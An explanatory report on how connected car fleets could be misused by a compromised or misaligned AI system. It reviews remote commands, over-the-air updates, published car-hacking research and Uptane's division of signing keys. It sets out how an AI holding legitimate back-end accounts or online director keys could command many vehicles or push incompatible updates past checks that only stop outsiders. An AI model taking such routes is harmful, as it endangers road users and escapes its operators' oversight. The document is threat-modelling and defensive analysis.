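# Connected vehicle fleets as a physical attack surface for compromised AI

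## What is a connected fleet, and who can send it commands?

A connected vehicle is a car, van or lorry with a permanent data link to servers run by its manufacturer or operator. The company can use those servers to locate the vehicle, unlock it, install new software on it and, in some models, prevent its engine from starting. All the vehicles that take commands from the same servers make up a fleet, whether they are taxis or delivery vans under one owner or a million privately owned cars of one make.

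The analyst firm Berg Insight counted 338.0 million cars with a built-in connection in use worldwide at the end of 2025, according to figures published by the trade site I-Connect007. About 83 percent of the new cars shipped that year had one, and the firm expects 583.1 million connected cars by the end of 2030. No single system commands all connected cars, because manufacturers have separate back ends (the servers, databases and staff tools a company uses to monitor and command its fleet). These back ends may be less separate than they appear, though, because Berg Insight also lists outside suppliers that provide carmakers with back ends and update services.

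Robotaxi fleets are tiny compared with the world's total number of connected cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US market, had recalled 4,488 driverless cars, apparently every one it had on American roads. That is one Waymo for roughly every 75,000 connected cars in the world. The company is growing fast. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gave a figure of 4,000 cars in October 2026 and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) mentions a target of 8,000 for the end of 2026. A robotaxi also depends on software for far more than a private car does, so the number of vehicles is a poor measure of risk.

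Companies built this central control for convenience, repairs and the recovery of stolen cars, but it also lets one wrong instruction reach many heavy machines. An AI system with access to a back end could use this control to injure people on a large scale if somebody took the system over or if it pursued goals its operators never intended. Assessing that risk requires some understanding of how an instruction gets from a server to a door lock or a brake.

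### From a phone to a door lock

Suppose a car's owner is at the office and uses a phone app to unlock the car for a friend. The phone has no direct connection to the car, so the app sends a request over the internet to the manufacturer's back end, which checks the owner's account and sends an unlock order over the mobile network. The car's telematics unit, which holds the data connection to the outside, receives the order. It is one of the car's control units, or ECUs, small computers that each run a function such as braking or door locks. The telematics unit passes the order to the in-vehicle network, the wiring and protocols that control units use to exchange messages. The best-known of these protocols is the CAN bus. The control unit for the doors receives the message and runs the lock motor. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through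 Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain of app, cloud platform, telematics unit, CAN bus and control units as the general design of a connected car.

The telematics unit is the link that would be most familiar to a phone owner. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan, 2025) describes Tesla's version as a 4G modem, a built-in SIM and the software that manages the network connection. Unlike a phone, which has an airplane mode and a switch for mobile data, a car's telematics unit has no network settings that the owner can access. The manufacturer decides how it chooses a network.

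A door lock is minor, but the same car also contains control units for the engine and brakes. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of control units in a conventional car at about 100, connected through a central gateway that routes messages between networks. Wang and colleagues write of hundreds. Newer designs have fewer, more powerful computers. In a software-defined vehicle, one central computer coordinates functions across the whole car, and the telematics unit connects that computer to the manufacturer's cloud. This saves wiring and makes updates easier, but it also concentrates control of the car in one place. Sghaier and colleagues warn that a flaw in shared software could give an attacker control of several functions at once.

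A connected car can receive commands from its owner through the app, from the manufacturer and, for company cars, from the fleet manager. Outside software can also send commands if the owner allows it. Tesla's *Vehicle Commands*, a reference page for developers, states that the car must have the outside application's virtual key installed, and that a program on the sender's side signs each command with that key. The car rejects unsigned commands, although most business vehicles and Model S and X cars from before 2021 do not need the signing program. A valid signature proves which key approved the command, but the car cannot check whether a person or a program used the key, or for what purpose.

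### Commands, updates and assistance

A remote command, such as unlocking a door, is an order from the back end that the vehicle carries out at once. The available commands vary by manufacturer. Tesla's list for developers includes trivial ones, such as adjusting the seat heaters or music volume, as well as starting the car, capping its top speed, sending a destination to its navigation system and scheduling a software update. Several commands, such as those for the horn and windows, work only when the car is parked, and none can steer or brake the car. The list covers only what Tesla offers to outsiders, and the company's own staff may be able to send more.

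GM goes further. *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance* describes one command that stops an engine from restarting after it has been turned off, and another that slows a moving car to a stop during a police pursuit. According to PursuitResponse, a site about police pursuits, the second command gradually reduces engine power but leaves the steering and brakes working, so the driver can still pull over. Before the signal is sent, the owner files a police report and officers say when conditions are right. An OnStar adviser then sends the command. In its description, GM does not say whether the software would block the signal if someone skipped these steps.

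A remote command, such as unlocking a car by phone, takes effect in seconds. Each Tesla command carries a single vehicle's identification number, so a sender must send a thousand commands to reach a thousand cars. This would be tedious by hand, but a program could do it easily unless the back end limits how many commands one sender may issue.

An over-the-air (OTA) update replaces a vehicle's software, so it can change anything that software controls. According to Sghaier and colleagues, suppliers write much of the new code, and the manufacturer integrates it and uploads it to cloud servers, from which the vehicles download it. In many older cars, OTA updates reach only the entertainment system, and the other control units keep their factory software for life. In a software-defined vehicle, an update can add functions that control the car's movement, such as adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping.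 Updates are slower than commands. The car has to be online to download the file and usually has to be parked while it installs, often at a time the owner has agreed to. Tesla's list includes a command that cancels an installation during the countdown, before it begins. Updating a large fleet commonly takes days or weeks, partly because careful manufacturers release an update to small groups first. Cryptographic signatures protect the file in transit.

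Updates are slow, but the manufacturer can use one file to change every car of a given type, and the change lasts until the next update. A single operator can update a small fleet faster than a manufacturer can update its cars. When Waymo filed its two recalls in November 2026, each covering all 4,488 cars, it had already fixed one of the two problems with software, according to Rivers.

Remote assistance exists only for driverless vehicles. These vehicles have an automated driving system, which the US Commerce Department defines in BIS's *Connected Vehicles* as the software that lets a vehicle operate without a driver's input. Occasionally the system meets a situation it cannot resolve, such as a lorry unloading across the lane, and the vehicle slows or stops and requests help. A member of staff looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a way round, but the vehicle's own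 software still steers and brakes. Each answer therefore changes one decision by one vehicle while it waits. The number of vehicles that staff can influence in an hour is limited by how many people are on shift, though that limit would rise if software gave the answers.

### What stands between the software and the wheels

The harm a bad command could do depends heavily on the car's controls and on who is using them. In most cars on the road, a steel column joins the steering wheel to the front wheels, and the brake pedal pushes fluid through pipes to the brakes. Electronics also control a motor that assists the steering and an anti-lock system that can change the brake pressure. A bad command to either could startle a driver or cause a crash, but the driver has a physical connection to the wheels and can resist it.

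A car that steers or brakes by wire has no mechanical link, in normal use, between the driver's controls and the wheels or brakes. Sensors measure how the driver moves the steering wheel or pedal, a computer works out what the driver wants, and a motor carries it out. Sghaier and colleagues describe a braking system in which a local control unit sends sensor readings to a central computer, the central computer calculates the braking force, and the local unit converts the result into signals for the brakes. Engineers give by-wire systems backup circuits because a single failure would otherwise leave the driver unable to steer or brake. But the pedal still controls the brakes through software, which an update can replace. A driver who sees that something is wrong therefore has fewer ways to respond than in a car with a mechanical link.

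A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel. When it cannot continue safely, its last resort is to enter a stable stopped state called the minimal risk condition. Stopping is usually sensible for one car, but when many cars stop together they block streets, as robotaxis have done.

Waymo's trouble on freeways in autumn 2026 illustrates how much depends on the software and the operator when a car has no driver. The recall documents, as Rivers reports them, list eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. One car also tried to pass police who were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. A human driver would probably have noticed the patrol cars. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then withdrew freeway trips across the country, so one operator's central decision changed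 where thousands of vehicles could drive.

### Compromised and misaligned AI

An AI system connected to a back end could misuse it because the AI is compromised or misaligned. A compromised AI is one whose behaviour an outsider has altered or taken over. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and operators did not intend, with no outsider involved. Ordinary software faults fall into neither category. In the account of Waymo's freeway errors, for example, the software handled closed lanes badly.

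The vehicle might receive the same command whether the cause is compromise or misalignment. To compromise a system, an attacker must find a way in and may leave traces or run into a defence, so ordinary computer security (closing flaws, checking identities, watching for intruders) applies directly to this case. A misaligned system may not need to break in. If the company has given it an account that can send commands or approve updates, its commands carry valid signatures and arrive through the normal channel. The check that makes a Tesla reject unsigned commands would not stop them.

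The authority a company gives an AI system therefore matters as much as the company's security against intruders. Limits on what a legitimate account can do, such as a cap on the number of vehicles it can command or a requirement for a second person's approval, apply whether an outsider breaks in or an AI system misuses the access it was given. Defences that only block outsiders don't apply in the second case.

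### Musk's warning to the governors

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was one of the people who warned early on that somebody might seize a whole fleet. On July 15, 2017, he took questions at a meeting of US governors in Providence, Rhode Island (pictured in Korosec, 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*). Doug Burgum, then governor of North Dakota and a former Microsoft executive, asked how Tesla protected its cars against hackers, according to Brown, in *Elon Musk Just Revealed Why a Mass Tesla Hack is 'Impossible'*. Musk replied that a fleet-wide hack was one of the biggest concerns for autonomous vehicles. Highways Magazine's *Musk fears a fleet-wide hack of driverless vehicles* (2017) quotes him calling its prevention "my top concern from a security standpoint".

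His example, a joke at his hosts' expense, was that someone who had hacked every autonomous Tesla could send them all to Rhode Island as a prank, and that would be the end of the company. The example works only for self-driving cars, which Tesla was still trying to build. Tesla's current command list includes one that sends a destination to the car's navigation. A driver can ignore the route that appears on the screen, but a car that drives itself would follow it.

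The news site Electrek quotes Musk describing two protections. He said that systems inside the car, such as the powertrain, have their own encryption, so an intruder who gained access to the car still could not control the engine or the brakes. Musk has a commercial interest in this claim, and published attacks are a better test of it. He also said that occupants must have the final say, through a button that "no amount of software can override" and that would return control to them and cut the link to the servers.

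Musk had outside hackers in mind, and separate encryption for the brakes defends against people who lack the keys. A misaligned AI system working inside the company might have them. The button would work against both, because it cuts off any sender. But somebody in the car has to press it, and a robotaxi driving to its next passenger is empty.

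## Has anyone taken control of cars from a distance?

Yes, security researchers have done it repeatedly since 2011, and some controlled the brakes or steering. In the early cases they broke into the car itself through its radio links or entertainment system, usually one car at a time. From about 2022, researchers also found ways in through the manufacturers' back-end systems. In the most serious of these cases, they could control any customer's car, but only using the functions in the owner's app.

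### Attacks on the car itself

In 2010 a team led by Stefan Savage of the University of California San Diego and Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington connected to the in-vehicle network of an ordinary modern car to test how well it would resist an attacker already inside the network. It hardly resisted at all. The team could override every computer control system, including those for the brakes and the engine, and could clamp or release a single brake whatever the driver did with the pedal. They told owners in UC San Diego's announcement, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), not to worry too much yet, because such an attack took a lot of skill and they knew of nobody targeting cars. But they also called the work "a wake-up call" for the makers of future cars.

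Critics pointed out that someone who can get into a car to attach a computer can also cut its brake lines. The team accepted the criticism and designed a second study to address it. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) mapped the ways data can enter a mass-produced saloon from outside and sorted them by how close an attacker has to come. Sometimes a mechanic or the driver unknowingly does the attacker's work. Short-range radio, such as Bluetooth, works from 5 to 300 metres away, depending on the type. The car's mobile connection works from anywhere with coverage.

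The team tested one or two examples of each and got in every time. A mechanic's diagnostic tool, the CD player, the hands-free phone system and the cellular modem each gave them control of the car without direct physical access. They could then send it commands over the internet, track its position and speed, and listen to conversations in the cabin. They demonstrated that this was enough to steal the car or spy on its occupants. They could also have controlled the brakes and engine, since the 2010 tests had shown that someone on the in-vehicle network could do so.

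Manufacturers had connected entertainment systems to the in-vehicle network, so a flaw in the CD player could give an attacker a way into the rest of the car, including the brakes. They had connected them because the stereo plays the warning chimes, the display shows messages from other systems, and a shared connection makes it easier to update all the control units.

Attackers mostly could not control steering in 2011 because hardly any cars let a computer turn the wheels. Checkoway and colleagues listed steering and the parking brake among the last functions that computers did not control, although some cars could already partly park themselves. Manufacturers have since given software some control of steering, for instance to keep a car in its lane, so the same sort of break-in can now affect steering too.

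In the 2011 paper, the team also considered how an attacker could reach many cars. A dealership's diagnostic computer connects to every car that comes in for service, so an attacker who controlled it could reach all of them. The team did not test their methods on other models, but they thought there was good evidence that some attacks of this kind would work on them, because manufacturers build many models on a few shared platforms.

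Four years later, researchers took over a Jeep Cherokee on a highway. According to Hegyi and Erdődi (2025), in *Connected and Exposed*, the researchers got in from more than a mile away through the Jeep's Uconnect system, which runs its entertainment and online services. They could disable the brakes, cut the engine and control the steering. gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, adds the accelerator to the list. Few public demonstrations have reached so many driving functions from a distance. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, then announced a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States that it thought needed a software update to fix the flaw, according to Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*.

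Devices added after a car leaves the factory can also make it vulnerable. Hegyi and Erdődi report that in 2015 researchers at UC San Diego operated the wipers and brakes of a 2013 Corvette through a small device plugged into its diagnostic socket. Insurance firms and fleet operators were using such devices at the time. A driver who accepted one for a cheaper policy effectively gave the insurer's supplier a way to reach the brakes.

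Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, did something similar to Tesla's cars. Hegyi and Erdődi describe an attack on a Model S in which Keen could open the doors remotely and apply the brakes while the car was moving. They date it to 2018, but Keen's own paper, *0 Days And Mitigations Roadways To Exploit And Secure Connected BMW Cars*, dates the group's two remote attacks on Teslas to 2016 and 2017. The dates matter because Elon Musk claimed in July 2017 that separate encryption protected the engine and brakes. Keen's work shows that an intruder could reach the brakes of at least some Teslas in those years, but Tesla may have added the protection afterwards.

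Between early 2017 and early 2018, Keen then broke into several BMW models, partly with physical access and partly from a distance, without the driver having to do anything. BMW confirmed the findings and rolled out fixes for all of them.

More recent work on Tesla has examined the cars' mobile connection rather than their software. Bitsikas and colleagues parked a 2024 Model 3 and a Cybertruck in a tent that blocks radio signals and set up a private mobile network inside it. They assumed an attacker with a transmitter near the car but no access to its software or to Tesla's servers. The cars revealed the permanent identity number of their SIM, which makes a car easy to track. They also connected to a fake mobile mast and accepted text messages and emergency broadcasts without notifying the driver.

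None of this reached a driving function, but an attacker could cut the car's connection to Tesla, and the driver might not notice. The same connection carries software repairs and, in many cars, the automatic call for help after a crash. Bitsikas and colleagues argue that the weaknesses conflict with UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity. When they told Tesla, the company replied that some of the problems might lie with the modem's suppliers, Quectel and Qualcomm, and both said they would investigate. If Tesla is right, other makes of car with the same parts may have the same weaknesses.

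Cars themselves still have security flaws. In July 2026, *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported one that affected models from Honda, Toyota and Jeep, among others. Bluetooth in cars normally works over about ten metres, so a thief would have to walk up to each car. A false phone mast is similarly limited to the vehicles around it.

### Attacks on the back end

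An attacker who goes through the manufacturer's servers does not have to be near any car. Shubham Shah, a security researcher who specialises in websites and online systems, explains why these servers are hard to hide in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (2026). He points out that whatever hardware a car contains, it connects to some service that "by design, has to be reachable from the internet". The owner's phone has to reach that service from an office or a hotel, so anyone else can at least try to connect to it.

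In 2022, according to Hegyi and Erdődi, a group of researchers got into the internal systems of several manufacturers through badly protected interfaces and retrieved location histories and personal data from thousands of vehicles. In *Hacking Two Automakers*, Shah and Curry (2026) list ten makes whose vehicles they had already found ways to control remotely: Honda, Acura, Nissan, Infiniti, Hyundai, Genesis, Ford, Porsche, Kia and Subaru.

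In December 2024 it emerged that data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas had been openly accessible on the internet for several months. Volkswagen's software subsidiary, Cariad, handled the data for all four brands. The data included precise locations and owners' home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. A group of ethical hackers found the leak after a whistleblower's tip, gHale reports, and the company closed it before attackers used it. The leak didn't let anyone control a car, but the case shows how competing brands can depend on one cloud service, so that a single mistake exposes all their customers.

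Shah and Sam Curry published their own disclosure on November 7, 2026. Earlier that year, they had got into the servers that handle customer logins for two carmakers, which they agreed not to name. They could then create a valid login for any customer account on the affected systems. If the customer had a connected car, the login gave them the same access as the owner's app. They could locate the car, read data about its condition, lock and unlock its doors, and start and stop its engine. The disclosure does not list steering or braking among these functions.

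Mascellino (2026), in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, explains that Shah and Curry got in through an administration console on the login servers that still had its default password. Both carmakers used identity software from ForgeRock, now part of Ping Identity, and ForgeRock recommends removing or protecting the console before the system goes into use. The carmakers did have some protection, since Shah and Curry also had to get past a firewall.

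The two researchers changed the email address and password on a test account, signed in through the ordinary app, and unlocked and started a car with its owner present. A real victim might not have noticed, because changing the login details did not sign the owner out of the app and the researchers could divert its notifications away from the owner's phone.

The researchers tested the complete method only on US accounts and vehicles, although the login systems served customers in several regions. Because the companies are anonymous, outsiders cannot work out how many cars the flaw exposed. Both manufacturers fixed it within about two hours of hearing about it and replaced the affected passwords and keys. They made the repairs on their own servers, so no car needed new software, whereas Fiat Chrysler had needed a recall to repair the Jeep.

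In July 2026 Shah and Curry also looked at the Australian systems of one of the two carmakers. An attacker who had only a car's number plate could have taken over the owner's account and unlocked the car. Shah says the attacker could also have had access to the horn and engine functions. The exposed data included names, phone numbers and scrambled passwords. Mascellino notes that Shah does not say when he reported the Australian findings or whether the company has fixed the flaws.

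In the Australian work, Shah and Curry found an internal tool on the public internet that let employees work with customer accounts and real vehicles "with very few restrictions". The tool could look up customers, switch on features in a car and add a second user to an account. They could not use it to unlock a car or start an engine. For that they needed the identity system, which stores customers' accounts and has no vehicle commands of its own. But whoever controls that system can sign in as any customer and send commands to that customer's car. A carmaker that had an AI system manage customer accounts might not realize that this also gave the AI power over vehicles.

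The cars in these tests worked as designed, obeying commands that appeared to come from the owner's account. Protections inside the car, such as a barrier between the entertainment system and the brakes, would not have protected the door locks. Nordqvist (2026) likewise writes in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that controls inside the vehicle cannot protect information that a server exposes, but adds that a secure login cannot replace those controls.

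### A count of 413 flaws

A Swedish study of reported flaws suggests that Shah and Curry's results reflect a wider problem than bad luck at a few companies. According to the University of Gothenburg's summary, *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car*, weaknesses have moved from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to it.

Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology collected 413 flaws in automotive software reported between January 2022 and September 2024. Their main source was the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws, which they checked against other security sources. They sorted the flaws by type of software affected, severity and the stage of development at which each arose, and compared the results with research covering 2010 to 2019.

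External applications, meaning software outside the car, accounted for the largest share of flaws at 36.2 percent, followed by chips and their embedded software at 23.5 percent and telematics at 14.8 percent. About 45 percent of all the flaws were rated high severity. According to the researchers, the share in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled since the earlier period. Because a new way of sorting flaws could by itself produce such a jump, they also applied the older study's method to the newer records. The share of external software still rose, Öz reports.

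Nordqvist points out that the figures describe the mix of reported flaws, which depends on what researchers and companies look for and choose to publish. When people who specialise in websites take an interest in cars, they find flaws in websites. I-Connect007's figures on the growth of connected cars also suggest a simpler explanation, that there are now far more apps and cloud services to find flaws in. The larger share therefore does not mean that a driver's risk has tripled, or that the software inside cars has become safer.

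Each of the 413 entries describes a weakness in a piece of software, not a hacked car, and that software might be in millions of vehicles or very few. Exploiting a flaw may require physical access or rare conditions, and many of the flaws give an attacker no way to reach the brakes. Basu stressed that not every flaw can be exploited remotely, and that the research cannot establish what share of cars someone could hack. Only 17 car-related flaws from those years appear in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of weaknesses that attackers have used. Most of the 413 were also missing from the other records of exploitation that the researchers checked.

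Totals like this also depend on how people count. In *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, Basu and Staron (2025) found 1,663 automotive flaws reported from 2018 to September 2024, or almost 250 a year. The newer study's 413 flaws come to about 150 a year for the last part of the same period. The two studies probably defined automotive software differently, though such flaws may instead have become rarer.

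The count may also miss some of the flaws that matter most for fleets. Basu said that she and her colleagues were surprised at how basic some of the weaknesses were, such as passwords that nobody had changed since installation. Seventeen days later, Shah and Curry published a flaw of this kind that opened every customer account at two carmakers. A database of flaws in software products may not include it, because a password left unchanged on one company's server is a mistake in how that company set up its software.

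The researchers also scanned 20 open-source projects that carmakers use in vehicles or in developing them. They found 827 libraries with known weaknesses. A library is ready-made code that programmers build into their own products, and several of the projects used the same ones. Carmakers also share chips, so a weakness in one component can appear in several makes of vehicle, even when the carmakers' back ends are completely separate. The 20 projects may not represent the whole industry, and a weak library in a project does not prove that any particular car contains it in a form an attacker could use.

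### Criminals and moving cars

Nearly all cases so far come from people who reported what they found, and there is much less evidence of malicious use. In 2010 the San Diego and Washington researchers knew of no attackers interested in cars. Shah and Curry report no malicious use of the flaws they found in 2026, though Mascellino notes that they do not say whether anyone checked. No criminal is publicly known to have steered a moving car from a distance.

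That is a serious objection to treating fleets as a physical danger. Researchers have known since 2011 that remote control of a car is possible, and hundreds of millions of connected cars are now on the road. If causing crashes this way were easy, somebody might have done it by now. The attacks that reached the driving functions were also difficult, because specialists had to study a particular model, often for a long time, to gain control of one car.

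Criminals may have had little reason to try, however. Checkoway and colleagues considered what an attacker might want from a hacked car, and demonstrated theft and surveillance. A thief wants the car in one piece. Someone who wants to injure a particular person has simpler methods, such as cutting the brake lines, as critics of the 2010 study pointed out. So the lack of criminal crashes may reflect criminals' motives as much as the cars' security. It is weak evidence about what a hostile state would do, and even weaker evidence about a misaligned AI system, whose goals might have nothing to do with money.

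The difficulty of the early attacks is also a poor guide to how hard it is to attack cars through a back end, because the effort there does not grow with the number of cars. Once Shah and Curry had found one way into the login servers, they could access any customer's account. An attacker can reach a car this way without being near it or having studied that model. Two weeks of research on the Australian identity system is a lot of work for one car, but almost nothing per car when spread over every customer of a large manufacturer.

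Central control also helps defenders, since they can close a hole for every customer at once. The two carmakers did this about two hours after the researchers told them. But the default password had presumably been in place since somebody installed the console, and a malicious intruder would not have reported it. Even in two hours, a program can send a great many commands.

Back-end access has not so far given anyone control of a car's steering or brakes. With every account at both carmakers, Shah and Curry could have found, unlocked and started a huge number of cars, but could not have steered or braked them. Those powers are useful to a thief or a stalker, and used on many cars at once they could cause a good deal of disruption, but they fall far short of what researchers did to one Jeep in 2015. The size of that gap depends on which commands each manufacturer builds into its back end,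 such as GM's command to slow a moving car, and on how much of a car its updates can change.

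## How does an update reach a million cars, and what protects it?

A supplier's programmers send an update to the carmaker. Cars download it from the carmaker's servers and check its digital signatures before installing it. In a simple system, all the signatures come from one secret key, and anyone who steals that key can put any software on every car. Better systems split the power to sign among several keys and keep the most important ones offline. This protects well against key theft, but not against harmful software that authorized people have approved.

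### From the programmer to the brakes

Uptane, a public standard for securing vehicle updates, includes the example of a supplier that has revised the software for a brake control unit used in every model of an SUV. Suppliers make most of a car's control units and maintain their software. The 2016 paper *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues) describes how a supplier may subcontract part of this work to a second firm, which may subcontract part of it to a third. The carmaker may never see the source code for the brakes of its own cars.

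A build system, usually one or more servers, turns the source code into an image, a file with everything the control unit needs to run. Whoever controls the build system can put something into the image that appears nowhere in the source code, so programmers would not find it by rereading their own work.

A program then reduces the image to a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The supplier puts the hash in a small metadata file with the image's name and size, and signs that file with a private key, which it keeps secret. This protects the image just as well as signing it directly. The car holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. Some suppliers leave the signing to the carmaker.

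The carmaker must check that the file it received is the one the supplier sent. Uptane's deployment guide suggests confirming this by a separate route, such as a video call in which the supplier reads out the hashes. The guide dates from June 2023, and faked video has since made such a call weaker proof. The carmaker then tries the software on vehicles reserved for testing. If those vehicles work properly, it updates the database that determines which cars receive the software, and a careful company starts with a small group.

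The remaining steps need no people at the carmaker. Each car sends the server a list of the software on its control units, and every unit signs its own entry. The server works out which images the car needs and whether any conflict, then signs a set of instructions for that car. The car can download the images from almost anywhere, because any tampering on the way would change their hashes.

Inside the car, one control unit, which Uptane calls the primary, checks the signatures and the image for the others. It passes the image to the brake unit, which checks again before installing it, normally while the car is parked. If the brake unit has enough memory, it keeps a copy of the old software in case the new version doesn't start. Its report of what it has installed then goes back to the carmaker.

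Signatures protect the update image between the signer and the car. Before signing, everything depends on the programmers, the build system and the companies that run them. This group is larger for software-defined vehicles, because outside firms stay in constant contact with the manufacturer to operate its updates, according to Sghaier and colleagues.

### Why one key is not enough

The cheapest way to run this system is with one key that signs everything. The company then has to decide where to keep it.

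Keeping a signing key on the update server lets it sign different instructions for each of a million cars as they request them. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos, 2018) says carmakers were forced into this arrangement because they needed to choose software for each vehicle using up-to-date information. But anyone who breaks into the server can also use the key, and could compromise a great many vehicles.

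A signing key kept in a safe is much harder to steal than one kept online, but somebody has to fetch it for every signature, so the company cannot use it to sign a separate response for each car. Thieves or dishonest employees can still steal it, and the company can lose it. The *Security* page of The Update Framework, a widely used system for protecting software updates, lists the theft of a single key as a weakness whether the key is online or offline.

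Break-ins at companies that distribute software are common enough to plan for. Kuppusamy and colleagues' 2016 paper lists more than a dozen organisations whose software repositories attackers compromised at least once, including Microsoft, Adobe, Apache and Linux. In one case, a server that distributed copies of a popular database tool delivered an altered version that let attackers into the machines of people who installed it.

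Recovering from the theft of a single key is also difficult. The company has to tell its cars to stop trusting the old key and accept a new one, but the cars can only recognise a genuine message by its signature, which the thief can also produce. The thief could send the cars a replacement key first and lock the company out of its own fleet.

The Update Framework was built on the assumption that somebody will eventually steal a key. Its designers therefore tried to limit what any one key can do and to make keys easy to replace. They call this principle compromise resilience.

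### How Uptane divides the power to sign

Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute developed Uptane, an adaptation of The Update Framework for cars, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. Many people in the industry now treat it as the de facto standard, according to *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025).

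Uptane uses two repositories, which are servers that hold update files and signed information about them. The image repository holds every software image that the carmaker and its suppliers have approved. People run it and add images perhaps every two weeks or every month. They sign with offline keys, which they might keep on a USB stick in a safe-deposit box. The director repository chooses which approved images each car should install. An automated process runs it, using online keys and a private database of every vehicle and its control units.

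A car that checks updates properly installs an image only if both the director and the image repository have signed for it. An attacker who breaks into the director can therefore choose among approved images but cannot add a new one. Stealing the image repository's keys lets an attacker approve a malicious image, but the car won't install it unless the director also selects it.

Each repository also divides its signing among four roles, and each role has its own keys.

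The root role signs the list of public keys that the car should trust for all four roles. A car leaves the factory with a copy of this list. A replacement list from the carmaker needs enough signatures from the old root keys and enough from the new ones, so an outsider cannot replace the keys just by publishing a new list.

The targets role signs the descriptions of the images. On the image repository, these give each image's name, size and hash, and Uptane recommends adding the type of hardware it fits and a release counter that rises with each version. The carmaker can delegate part of this role, so that the brake supplier signs only for brake software. On the director, the targets role signs the instructions for a particular car, including the serial number of the control unit that should install each image. The director may not delegate this role.

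The snapshot role signs a list of which versions of the targets files belong together. Without this list, an attacker could offer a car genuine files from different dates, and the resulting software might not work together.

The timestamp role signs a short notice of the latest snapshot. On the director, this notice should expire quickly, for example after a day. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled a car's connection could keep sending it last month's validly signed files, and the car would treat them as current. This is called a freeze attack. To detect it, the car needs the correct time, and Uptane advises against getting the time from GPS because civilian GPS signals are easy to fake.

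### Thresholds

A role can also require signatures from several keys. For the root role, Uptane gives the example of eight administrators with one key each, at least five of whom must sign. For the targets role on the image repository, it suggests requiring signatures from three of four keys.

Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing any particular key, and that each theft is independent of the others. With a single key, the thief succeeds one time in 20. If the role needs three keys out of four, the chance of stealing enough of them falls to about 1 in 2,000, and with five out of eight it is about 1 in 65,000. These figures hold only if the thefts are independent, which they are not if all eight keys are in the same safe, because a thief who opens it gets every key.

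Thresholds also protect against the loss of a key, but this can make theft easier. Uptane's minimum for a supplier's role is one key out of two, so that the supplier can still sign if it loses one. Under the same assumptions, the thief's chance of success rises from 5 percent to almost 10 percent, because either key will do. Uptane recommends a higher threshold for roles that cover more control units, but each carmaker has to decide how many keys must sign an update to the brakes.

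The director's online roles can use one key each. Several keys on the same server would add no protection, since an intruder who controlled the server could use them all.

### Full and partial verification

Some control units are slow and have very little memory, so Uptane allows two levels of checking.

In full verification, a unit first makes sure it has the right time. It then checks the director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order. If the director has ordered a new image, the unit checks the same four files from the image repository and compares the two descriptions of the image. The size and hash must agree, as must the hardware type and release counter if the carmaker includes them in the comparison. The unit also refuses an image with a lower release counter than its current software, which stops an attacker from bringing back an old version with a known flaw.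 Finally, it checks the image itself against the hash.

A unit that does partial verification checks the time and the director's targets file, and then checks the image against the hash in that file. It never checks the image repository, so it misses the main benefit of having two repositories. Someone with the director's targets key and a way to send messages on the in-vehicle network could make the unit install malicious software. The unit also has no really secure way to stop trusting a stolen key.

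The primary must always do full verification. In a 2016 paper, Kuppusamy and colleagues recommended it for every safety-critical unit as well. The current standard is less strict. Other units should do full verification if they can, but a carmaker can still comply if its brake units do only partial verification. The standard forbids remote updates to units that cannot do any verification.

### What a thief can do with each key

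Kuppusamy and colleagues also worked out what an attacker could do with different sets of stolen keys, and the table gives their results for units that do full verification. They assume the attacker controls the car's connection and holds enough keys to meet each role's threshold. In the 2016 design, the director was a single role with its own keys, and the snapshot role was called "release".

| Keys the attacker holds | What the attacker can do | What protection remains |
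|---|---|---|
| None | Block updates, let only part of one through, or read them if they are unencrypted | The car rejects altered and outdated software |
| Director | Combine genuine images that do not work together | The car still rejects altered and outdated software |
| Director, timestamp and snapshot | Also hide new updates from the car | As above, and the deception ends when a signed file expires |
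| The same three and one supplier's | Install any software on units whose images that supplier signs | Other suppliers' units still reject altered software |
| The same three and the main targets keys | Install any software on any unit | None, until the carmaker replaces the keys |
| Root | Replace the keys of every role and postpone expiry dates indefinitely | None, until the carmaker repairs the cars by hand |

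The second row matters most for automated systems. The director's keys are online and a program uses them continuously, so an AI system that ran a carmaker's updates could plausibly control them. With those keys alone, it could not write new brake software, but it could order thousands of cars to install genuine images that are incompatible with each other. A car whose control units cannot work together may not run properly. By default, only the director checks for such conflicts. Uptane describes an option in which the car also checks, using information that people have signed offline, which would reduce the director's power to cause them.

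Uptane also recommends that the director's automated processes be able to read the vehicle database and add records, but not change or delete old ones. An intruder could still send bad instructions, but would find it harder to hide them afterwards.

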